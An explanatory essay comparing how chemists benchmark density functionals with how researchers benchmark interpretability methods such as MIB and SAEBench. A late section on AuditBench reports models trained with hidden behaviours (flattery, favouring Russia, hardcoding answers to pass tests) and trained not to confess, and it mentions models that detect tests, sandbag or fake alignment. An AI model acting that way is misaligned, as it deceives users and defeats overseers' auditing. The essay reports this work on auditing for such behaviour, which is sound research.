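$$\text{WTMAD-2} = \sum_{i=1}^{55} \frac{N_i}{1505} \cdot \frac{56.84}{\overline{|\Delta E|}_i} \cdot \text{MAE}_i.$$

For set $i$, $N_i$ is the number of entries, $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ is the average size of the reference energies, and $\text{MAE}_i$ is the functional's mean absolute error. The figure 56.84 kcal/mol is the average of $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ over all sets. A set gets more weight if it has many entries or small reference energies.

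Bryenton and Johnson (2025), in *WTMAD-4*, calculated how much each set contributes for 19 typical functionals. BH76, a set of 76 barriers, has an average energy of 18.61 kcal/mol and a typical error of 4.81, so it adds

$$\frac{76}{1505} \times \frac{56.84}{18.61} \times 4.81 \approx 0.74 \text{ kcal/mol}$$

to the score. IL16, a set of 16 pairs of oppositely charged ions, has an average energy of 109.04 and a typical error of 0.59, and adds about 0.003. BH76 makes up 10.26% of the total and IL16 0.05%. A designer could double the error on IL16 and hardly change the score.

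The underlying problem is that a large energy doesn't imply a large error. Bryenton and Johnson's alternative, WTMAD-4, gives each set a fixed weight based on typical functionals' errors on it, so that every set contributes about 1 to 3%. They adjusted some weights by hand. For example, they raised BH76's weight because its barriers make up 40% of its category.

They also reject an intermediate scheme, WTMAD-3, in which no set counts for more than 15 entries. This criticism is weaker because their printed formula takes the larger of 15 and $N_i$, when a cap requires the smaller, and the shares in their table match the printed formula. With a real cap, BH76's share would fall to roughly 4%, but IL16 would still contribute less than 0.1%, so their main objection stands.

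Like WTMAD-4, GSCDB137's normalized error ratio divides each error by the error of good hybrid functionals on the same set. It then gives all 137 sets equal weight, so a set of four water clusters counts as much as a set of 876 barriers. The only set of vibrations gets less than 1% of the total weight.

Averaging the eight categories of property equally, instead of the 137 sets, changes the order of some functionals.

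| Functional | Average over 137 sets | Average over 8 categories |
|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| CF22D | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| ωB97X-V | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| revDSD-PBEP86-D4 | 1.52 | 1.47 |

CF22D drops from second place to fourth when the categories are weighted equally. Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer, since one category's score then depends entirely on a single set of vibrations. A chemist who cares about a particular property should look at the errors for that property.

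Even a small mistake in a weight can matter at the top of a ranking. The University of Bonn's *GMTKN55* download page corrects the average energy of one set from 414.73 to 468.39 kcal/mol, which raises the constant from 56.84 to 57.82 and scores by 1.7%. Bryenton and Johnson note that later papers used different values for the constant, perhaps inadvertently. In *Minimally Empirical Double Hybrid Functionals Trained Against the GMTKN55 Database*, the two best functionals score 2.19 and 2.23, a difference of 1.8%, so comparing scores from papers that used different constants could erase a gap of that size or double it.

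### Fitting to the test

A more serious problem is that the preprint ranked its functionals on the same database used to fit their parameters. The resulting scores show how well the functionals can fit the data, but they may be too optimistic for new molecules. Fitting a functional to WTMAD-2 also favors accuracy on the sets that WTMAD-2 weights heavily. Bryenton and Johnson point to one such functional that does poorly on the sets with little weight.

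The usual precaution is to hold some data back. Head-Gordon describes how his group trained candidate functionals on about 20% of some 5,000 energy differences and chose among them by their errors on the rest. For ωB97M-V, they screened about four trillion candidates. With that many candidates, the winner may have scored well partly because it happened to fit the held-out data. Many of the same molecules are now in GSCDB137, so ωB97M-V's high rank there isn't an independent result. Over the whole database, the ratio for PBE0, which was barely fitted, is about twice that for ωB97M-V, but on the transition-metal sets, which are new, the two are nearly equal (1.24 and 1.19).

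CF22D gives clearer evidence because it can be compared with MN15, the older functional it was based on. Its designers started from MN15's formula and used machine learning to fit it to more varied energies.

| Functional | All 137 sets | Electric-field properties | Vibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN15 | 1.98 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| CF22D | 1.25 | 1.98 | 2.86 |

The new fit improved the overall score but worsened the results for both other properties. CF22D has the largest average error on vibrations of the 14 hybrids, about 86 cm⁻¹, compared with 30 cm⁻¹ for good hybrids. Liang and Head-Gordon take this as a sign of overfitting to energies. The vibration result covers only weakly bound pairs, but the results on the five electric-field sets support the same conclusion.

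In *The quest for a universal density functional*, Peverati and Truhlar (2012) object to blaming the number of parameters. They argue that a formula without the right ingredients won't fit a broad range of data, however many parameters it has. They add that choosing which exact constraints to satisfy also draws on experience. Both points are fair, but a formula flexible enough to match its training data can still overfit.

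Another safeguard is to test on molecules that no chemist would have picked. Martin Korth and Stefan Grimme had a computer generate 165 random artificial molecules of eight atoms each, and GMTKN55 replaced them with 43 larger ones. Grimme calls such tests "mindless" and says they expose weaknesses that often don't show up in curated sets. The tests lose some of this value once designers train on them, as they do when they fit a functional to the whole of GMTKN55.

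### Where the hard molecules go

An average over many easy molecules can hide large errors on a few hard ones. The GSCDB137 database includes 200 atomisation energies from the W4-17 collection. Seventeen of these molecules are hard for most functionals because several arrangements of their electrons contribute significantly at once. The functional revDSD-PBEP86-D4 has an average error of about 3.4 kcal/mol on the 183 easier molecules and 11.8 on the 17 hard ones, but its average over all 200 would be 4.1. Liang and Head-Gordon keep the two groups as separate sets with equal weight, so the hard molecules make up half of this part of the score instead of 8.5%.

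Other hard cases are missing. The spin check removes molecules whose references are doubtful, and functionals often struggle on these same molecules. Liang and Head-Gordon set aside three molecules in very strong electric fields, where ωB97M-V had large errors with one set of orbitals but not with another. The database also omits the large stacked complexes on which CCSD(T) and DMC disagree. Leaving out doubtful references is right, because they could penalise a correct functional. But the scores then come from molecules that chemists already understand fairly well, and errors on the rest are probably larger.

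### Who builds the tests

Most of the curators also design functionals. Peverati and Truhlar tested 77 functionals, including at least 12 from their own group, on databases the group had built. Goerigk and Grimme first used GMTKN30 to check one of their own double hybrids. Head-Gordon's group designed several of the functionals that perform best on GSCDB137, and he part-owns the company behind Q-Chem, the program that ran most of the calculations. These groups decide which sets to keep and how to weight them, though none of this shows that the results are wrong.

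The curators do have a reason to build good tests, since they need reliable data to develop their own functionals, but the work brings little other reward. Liang and Head-Gordon thank the chemists who calculate reference values for work that can feel "exhausting and thankless". Machine learning may change this, because it requires far more data. Microsoft trained its functional Skala on about 150,000 accurate energy differences, many times more than any database in the table contains.

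Becke chose Pople's molecules because he had sceptics to persuade. Today, anyone can test a rival's functional without asking. GMTKN55 and GSCDB137 are free to download, and Brémond and colleagues count more than 600 functionals in a shared software library that over 30 programs can use. Goerigk and colleagues tested 217 versions of functionals, with and without corrections for dispersion. Others can also challenge the scoring because the errors for each set are published. Bryenton and Johnson used these errors to rescore 115 functionals without rerunning the calculations. A good result can lead to further tests. One way for a functional to qualify for Liang and Head-Gordon's test was to place in the top two of any energy category in an earlier benchmark.

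This only works for functionals that outsiders can run. Liang and Head-Gordon couldn't test Skala because Microsoft hadn't yet released its coefficients when they submitted their paper.

Users don't always follow benchmark results. In 2011 Goerigk and Grimme found that B3LYP was the worst of 23 hybrids for reaction energies. Yet according to Brémond and colleagues, the paper that introduced it was still the thirteenth most cited in all of science in 2025. Citations accumulate, so that ranking partly reflects earlier use. Peverati and Truhlar offer another explanation, that B3LYP's early successes gave it a good reputation among non-specialists that has been hard for better functionals to overcome.

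## Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Chemists can rank density functionals on GSCDB137 because CCSD(T) and similar methods provide a reference value for each entry. Interpretability researchers have no such value for a whole explanation. They instead benchmark a method by comparing its results with a slower measurement of the same quantity, running it on a network whose mechanism they already know, or checking whether it helps with a practical task.

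### What can stand in for a reference value

The closest equivalent to chemists' benchmarks is a slower measurement of the same quantity. For a single connection, exact activation patching shows how far off an attribution patching score is. A circuit's faithfulness can be checked against the output of the whole network. These comparisons work on any network and require no theory of how it works inside, but a circuit can match the network's output without correctly explaining how the network produces it.

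To test the explanation itself, researchers need a network whose workings they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a set of networks that they trained to contain chosen circuits. They call these networks semi-synthetic because training produces the weights but a person decides on the mechanism. With either tool, a researcher can check a method's result against the true connections. However, a method that finds a planted circuit may not find one that a network developed by itself. Compiled weights can be much tidier than learned ones, which may make the test too easy.

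A benchmark can test a method on a practical task, such as finding a model's hidden flaw, without defining a correct explanation. It needs a simple baseline, such as asking the model questions, because a method that requires access to the model's activations should do better than that. The result also depends on the user, who may misread a good tool's output.

### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies one set of tests to many of the field's methods. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable.

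Both tracks use four tasks. Models complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and answer school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily and the other two much less. The five models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), versions of Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and an InterpBench network. Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version, so all methods use the same comparison. Part of the test data is private, so it is harder to tune a method to the test than with the chemists' databases, whose reference values anyone can download.

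The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference when the circuit runs on the clean prompt and the rest of the network has its corrupted activations, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the logit difference when the whole network has its corrupted activations. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.80 for the whole network on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 would then have a faithfulness of (3.00 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or 0.79.

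A faithfulness score describes one circuit, but a method can produce circuits of any size. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and plots it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best.

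The two scores differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out heads working against the right answer will favor that answer more strongly than the whole network does. This raises CPR but worsens CMD. CPR therefore suits researchers looking for the parts that make the model good at the task, while CMD suits those trying to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

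On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a set with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. One set was probably built from the connections with the most positive effects, and the other from those with the largest effects in either direction.

### Which methods found the best circuits

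On MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching with integrated gradients beat plain attribution patching and most other methods. Mask optimisation, which trains a weight for every connection until a small set of connections reproduces the behaviour, also did well. Circuits made of connections were better than circuits made of whole components.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight more methods for finding circuits. One team, Nikankin and colleagues, dropped connections whose effect changed sign when they resampled the data, then optimised which of the rest to keep. The table gives CMD for this method and for versions of EAP on four of the 11 combinations of task and model. The last column is for the InterpBench network, whose true circuit is known, and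 gives the probability that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations as replacement | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
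| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Sign filtering | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

A curve would have a CMD of 0.75 if it stayed at zero until the circuit had half the connections and then rose in a straight line to 1. Random circuits score about 0.75, which suggests that a random half of the network does almost none of the task. All the real methods score far better than random circuits.

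The ranking of the real methods depends on the score used. Plain EAP matches or beats EAP-IG with blended prompts on CMD in 7 of the 11 combinations, although EAP-IG takes several times as long to run. EAP-IG does better on CPR in all 11. Arad and colleagues likewise conclude that no method is a clear winner.

A method can also do well on almost every combination of task and model but fail on one. Sign filtering has the best or joint best CMD on several combinations, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for a method that relies on resampling.

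The methods rank differently again on the known circuit. Using average activations as the replacement makes EAP's CMD worse on all 11 combinations but improves its score on the known circuit from 0.73 to 0.78. One likely reason is that MIB tests every circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use the same replacement to score connections. However, the known-circuit scores in the last column come from one network, so their order could be due to chance.

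CPR results also exist for exact patching of every connection, though only in the two smallest of the four ordinary models.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

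The last row averages the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a mask method, and it beats exact patching on all three. In chemistry, a functional that takes less compute can't be closer to the CCSD(T) value than CCSD(T) itself. The average can beat exact patching here because exact patching measures one connection at a time, while CPR depends on the combined effect of thousands of connections. Exact scores are therefore the right reference for judging estimates of single effects, but a poor one for judging circuits.

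None of these results include computing time. Arad and colleagues did not compare it, but they say that such a comparison would be valuable. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) rates the computing demands of methods for finding components only in broad terms. It puts causal attribution and circuit discovery among the most demanding and treats less demanding methods as ways to find candidates. MIB's results don't show which method gives the most accuracy for an hour of computing. Chemists can make a similar comparison by setting a functional's error beside how its computing time grows with molecule size.

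### Different circuits with a perfect score

The earlier example network outputs the larger of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The circuit containing only $y_1$ and the circuit containing only $y_2$ each output 1 on the clean prompt, as the whole network does, so both have a faithfulness of 1. The two circuits share no components, but no score based on faithfulness can distinguish them.

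The choice of circuit matters on other inputs. If a new prompt sets $y_1$ to 0 and $y_2$ to 1, the network still outputs 1, but the circuit with only $y_1$ outputs 0. A researcher who had settled on that circuit would wrongly predict that the behaviour disappears.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found this non-identifiability in toy networks, under stricter criteria than MIB's. More test prompts of the same kind don't resolve this, because all the candidates pass. Planting a mechanism helps, as long as nothing else in the network could do the same job. Otherwise a method can lose points for finding a working circuit that isn't the intended one.

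After finding a circuit, a researcher still has to work out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents what it calls the first benchmark for testing AI agents on this step. It builds on InterpBench, where the researchers know each component's intended role.

### Finding a variable inside an activation

When people add 25 and 17, they carry a one from the units to the tens. MIB's other track evaluates methods for finding whether and where a language model represents a variable like this carried one. The researcher uses a method to select part of an activation as the candidate location, replaces that part with its value from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the carried one had changed. The score is the percentage of cases in which it does.

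This track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, on facts about cities. Changing the variable for a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the language.

The leading baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses labelled examples to learn which directions in an activation carry the variable. Other methods learn to select individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The table gives results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

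| What the method replaces | Country of a city | Carried one | Position of the right answer | Answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Selected neurons | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Whole activation | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

Autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons here, with a lower layer average in all 12 such comparisons in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, though sometimes by only one point. That is a poor result for a tool meant to provide better units than neurons. However, the test suits DAS, because the researcher names the variable in advance and supplies labels for it. Autoencoders learn without labels and could still be useful for finding variables that nobody thought to name.

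In the competition, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions to its training, which raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method itself learns to compute them, so a higher score may mean a worse explanation. Density functionals with too many fitted parameters have a similar problem, but chemists can at least test those on new molecules with known energies.

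### Quick scores for sparse autoencoders

Designers of sparse autoencoders usually judge a new design by how few features it needs for each activation and how well it reconstructs the activation from them. A common measure of reconstruction is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where each $H$ is the language model's error in predicting the next word. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error with the original activations, $H^*$ with the reconstructed ones and $H_0$ with zeros in their place. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

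Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* whether such numbers predict anything users care about. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and measured each in eight ways. One measure, unlearning, tests whether switching features off can remove a model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge. Another, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender and tests whether removing a few features corrects it. A third measures absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" fires on most such words but skips some because more specific features fire on them instead.

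Quick scores such as reconstruction accuracy did not reliably predict results on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of detail, reconstructs activations slightly worse than its best rivals, yet it came first on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features. Larger sets of features improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Chemists do use a combined score, WTMAD-2, although its weights are also arbitrary and disputed.

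Later work has found problems with some of the practical measures. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Part of the audit used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 trained autoencoders had recovered those features. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the known features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the trained ones. When SCR removed 10 features, its correlation with true quality was 0.65, but with 500 features it was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score lower.

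A related measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether removing the features for one class, such as a profession, leaves the others intact. At its usual setting it had no correlation with true quality. It was also noisy. Chanin ran each measure five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s,$$

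where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs and 2.78 comes from the $t$-distribution for a sample of that size. For TPP with 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the threshold 0.083. One autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as another before the difference meant anything.

SCR and TPP are two of the five measures that Matryoshka won, so the evidence against quick scores is weaker than it looked in 2025. Some of it remains, because Matryoshka also led on absorption, RAVEL and a probing test that tracked true quality fairly well in the audit. Only 7 of 34 versions of the measures reliably distinguished four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, and four of those seven were the quick reconstruction measures. The reconstruction measures are precise but may not matter in practice, and most of the measures closer to practical use are too noisy to rely on.

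Each of Chanin's artificial activations is a sum of a few features, which is the structure sparse autoencoders assume in real networks. If real activations are structured differently, a measure could pass this audit and still be misleading. Failures are more informative than passes, because a measure that ranks the right answer below wrong ones even when the data fit this assumption is hard to defend.

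### Hidden behaviours for auditors to find

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find it. Three teams succeeded. Each team can take the test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding answers to pass coding tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of suitable answers alone or with such examples and a penalty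 for confessing, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many text openings, which the audited model then continued outside its usual chat format. The tool needs no access to activations.

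Tools that read or change activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where autoencoder features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though the agent succeeded in 15 with a tool that needed no activations.

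These numbers depend on the agent as well as the tool. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was an obvious clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person, might have followed up the clue.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. The winning tool works by continuing a text, which is most effective on models that learned the behaviour from texts, so part of its lead comes from how the behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training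 changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

### Models change, and molecules don't

A molecule's energy never changes, so a reference value stays useful until someone calculates a better one. Language models are replaced within a few years at most. MIB's ordinary models date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. A ranking of methods on these models may not hold for their successors. This is a concern because, in SAEBench, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR in Gemma-2 was absent in the smaller Pythia-160M.

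Researchers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but this takes more work than downloading GSCDB137 and running another functional. *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that most methods for finding circuits come with their own code and file formats, so anyone comparing them has to write conversions. Making suitable pairs of clean and corrupted prompts is another bottleneck, and has largely kept the field to the same few tasks. The toolkit is meant to put the methods behind one interface, much as chemists did with their shared library of functionals.

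Language models also differ from molecules in that some can detect when they are being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work with models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability or pretend to share their trainers' aims. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a circuit that faithfully reproduces its answers on test prompts may explain only its behaviour under test. This doesn't matter when GPT-2 is completing sentences about Mary and John, but it is a serious concern in an audit of a capable model, and adding more test prompts of the same kind won't fix it.

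### Whether usefulness is enough

Several circuits can pass the same test, and some measures of quality fail tests of their own. One response is to judge methods only by whether they help, which is roughly the view of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A developer who needs to find hidden behaviours can rank tools by how many each one finds, and nobody has to agree first on what counts as a correct explanation.

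Simple baselines make this standard hard to meet. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that ordinary logistic regression on activations beat probes built from autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues, who found that prompting a model changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting such features. Google DeepMind's team got similar results on a safety task and gave autoencoder research a lower priority, which it would not have done based on reconstruction scores alone.

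Developers most need these tools to find behaviours nobody planted, but AuditBench shows that a ranking of tools can carry over badly even between models with the same planted behaviours. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the text-continuation tool. On models trained on conversations, with penalties for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse. Both groups used the same underlying model and the same auditing agent. Testing only on the easier models would have led a developer to trust a tool that hardly helps on the harder ones.

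The density functional BLYP gave good results on ordinary small molecules, but these didn't carry over to artificial ones. Perdew responded by relying on exact constraints. Interpretability has no comparable list of constraints, so the nearest equivalent is to know enough about a mechanism to predict when a tool will fail.

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that knowledge either. In the network that outputs the larger of $y_1$ and $y_2$, a monitor that tracks only $y_1$ would look useful on every test prompt, and the circuit behind it would have a perfect faithfulness score. But the monitor would fail on the first prompt where $y_2$ acts alone. Patching the two components separately and then together would reveal beforehand that $y_2$ is a backup.

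## From average error to the risk of a large error

Most rankings that chemists publish use the mean absolute error, the average size of a functional's errors regardless of sign. But someone who calculates the energy of a new molecule gets a single error, which may be much larger than the average. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, argue that the mean absolute error gives users little idea of that risk, and propose two statistics that describe it directly.

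### Why the average isn't enough

If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, their average size would determine the width of the curve, and therefore the risk of a large error. 95% of errors would be smaller than about 2.5 times the average. Measurement errors often look like this because they combine many small, independent disturbances. But an approximate formula gives the same error every time someone repeats a calculation, and its errors only look random because users study different molecules.

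Pernot and Savin illustrate this with a toy model. Each "molecule" is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, its true property is $(1+x)^2$, and the approximation is the straight line $1 + 2.75x$, whose slope gives the smallest average squared error. The error is

$$e(x) = 1 + 2.75x - (1+x)^2 = 0.75x - x^2.$$

The error rises from 0 to a peak of 0.14 at $x = 0.375$, returns to 0 at $x = 0.75$ and falls to −0.25 at $x = 1$. If every $x$ is equally likely, three quarters of the errors are positive. About 40% lie between 0.10 and 0.14, because the error changes slowly near its peak. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution is most concentrated at its upper end, with no errors above the peak value.

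The mean absolute error here is 0.10, and 5% of errors are larger than 0.19. The bell-curve rule overestimates that threshold, giving 0.24. For the nine real functionals that Pernot and Savin tested, however, assuming a bell curve generally underestimated the size of large errors, even after allowing for each functional's bias.

The average can also mislead when errors do follow a bell curve, if the curve isn't centred on zero. A method that always gives an energy 2 kcal/mol too high has a mean absolute error of 2 kcal/mol, and its 95th percentile error is also 2. If a method has the same mean absolute error but its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 5% of them exceed 4.9 kcal/mol in size. The same average can therefore go with a 95th percentile error anywhere from 2 to about 5 kcal/mol. Subtracting 2 from every result removes the constant error, but subtracting a constant can't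 remove the scattered errors.

### The chance of an acceptable error

The first of Pernot and Savin's statistics is for users who know how large an error they can accept. For a tolerance $\eta$ and a test set of $N$ molecules with errors $e_i$, it is

$$C(\eta) = \frac{\text{number of molecules with } |e_i| \le \eta}{N}.$$

This statistic estimates the probability that the next error will stay within the tolerance. The other statistic, the 95th percentile error $Q_{95}$, starts from a chosen probability and gives the error size that 95% of the test cases do not exceed.

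Both depend on which molecules happen to be in the test set. The standard error of $C$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}}.$$

Pernot and Savin estimate the uncertainty in $Q_{95}$ with the bootstrap, redrawing the dataset many times with replacement to see how much $Q_{95}$ varies. They advise against trusting a $Q_{95}$ from fewer than about 100 cases. If no test case exceeds the tolerance, the formula for $C$ gives a standard error of zero, but the risk may still be above zero.

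Their main example is B3LYP on 222 molecules, with each atomisation energy divided by the number of atoms. About 85% of the errors are within 2 kcal/mol per atom. The standard error of that proportion is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 222} = 0.024$, so the chance of an error within that tolerance is roughly 80 to 90%. $Q_{95}$, the value that 95% of absolute errors fall below, is 4.4 kcal/mol per atom, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 5.5. The mean absolute error is only 1.2, so a user who relied on it alone could underestimate the risk of a large error.

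Three other functionals have nearly the same mean absolute error but different risks. All the errors in the table are in kcal/mol per atom.

| Functional | Mean absolute error | Median error | Share within 1 | $Q_{95}$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 75% | 2.5 (1.8–3.3) |
| PBE0 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 68% | 3.0 (2.5–4.0) |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90 | 0.30 | 76% | 3.9 (3.4–4.9) |

CAM-B3LYP has the smallest typical error and the largest $Q_{95}$. It might suit a chemist who screens thousands of molecules and checks the promising ones, while B97-1 is safer for someone who depends on a single result. Over all nine functionals, though, ranking by $Q_{95}$ gave much the same order as ranking by mean absolute error. $Q_{95}$ is useful mostly because it gives users realistic expectations of error, and only occasionally because it changes which functional ranks first.

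### Which molecules have the large errors

Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, describe a case where the choice of statistic does change which method ranks first. They compared MP2, an older method based on perturbation theory, with the machine-learning model SLATM-L2, using CCSD(T) energies for 6,211 small molecules as the reference. SLATM-L2 had a slightly lower mean absolute error (1.26 kcal/mol against 1.31), and more of its errors were under 1 kcal/mol (65% against 46%). But its $Q_{95}$ was higher, at 4.7 kcal/mol against 3.35 for MP2.

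SLATM-L2's largest errors were concentrated in molecules with several double bonds or rings. When Pernot and colleagues moved the 350 worst molecules into the training data, $Q_{95}$ fell to 2.49. Most of that improvement came from making the test easier, because deleting those molecules from the test set alone had lowered $Q_{95}$ to 2.71. The retrained model's mean absolute error was 0.83 kcal/mol, below the 1 kcal/mol threshold for chemical accuracy, but 29% of its errors were still above that threshold.

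A method with a much lower average error can still make some results worse. In a follow-up paper, Pernot and Savin (2020) compared two methods, LDA and mBJ, for calculating band gaps, the energies needed to free electrons to move through a solid. Switching from LDA to mBJ cut the mean absolute error from 1.17 to 0.50 electronvolts (eV). It improved 85% of the results, by 0.86 eV on average, and worsened the other 15%, by 0.37 eV on average.

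### Error bars for individual predictions

$Q_{95}$ gives every new molecule the same error bar. Error bars would be more useful if they were wide for difficult molecules and narrow for easy ones, but then the widths need to be checked. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) adapts tests for this from weather forecasting and machine learning. A method is calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the right value 95% of the time, its 50% intervals half the time, and so on. A method can be calibrated on average even if its intervals are too wide for some molecules and too narrow for others.

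Many methods give only a single uncertainty $u_i$ for each prediction. Pernot then calculates

$$z_i = \frac{e_i}{u_i}.$$

If the uncertainties are right and the errors have no bias, $z$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, both overall and within any group of predictions.

The BEEF functionals are among the few that come with uncertainties, calculated from the spread of results across many slightly different versions of a functional. For 257 heats of formation from one of them, the variance of $z$ was 1.28, close enough to 1 for a sample of that size. But it was above 3 for the predictions with the smallest uncertainties and about 0.5 for those with the largest. The error bars were therefore too narrow by a factor of at least 1.7 for the predictions that looked most reliable. Few of the other published uncertainties that Pernot tested were acceptable both on average and locally. *Negative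 impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) adds that a few extreme values can make the calibration statistics unreliable.

Pernot also used these tests to compare MP2 with SLATM-L2 again, and withdrew the earlier preference for MP2. MP2's errors scattered less than its overall uncertainty implied for some energies and more for others, so a single error bar didn't suit all its predictions. This comparison differed slightly from the earlier one, because it used the version of SLATM-L2 retrained on the 350 molecules where its errors had been largest.

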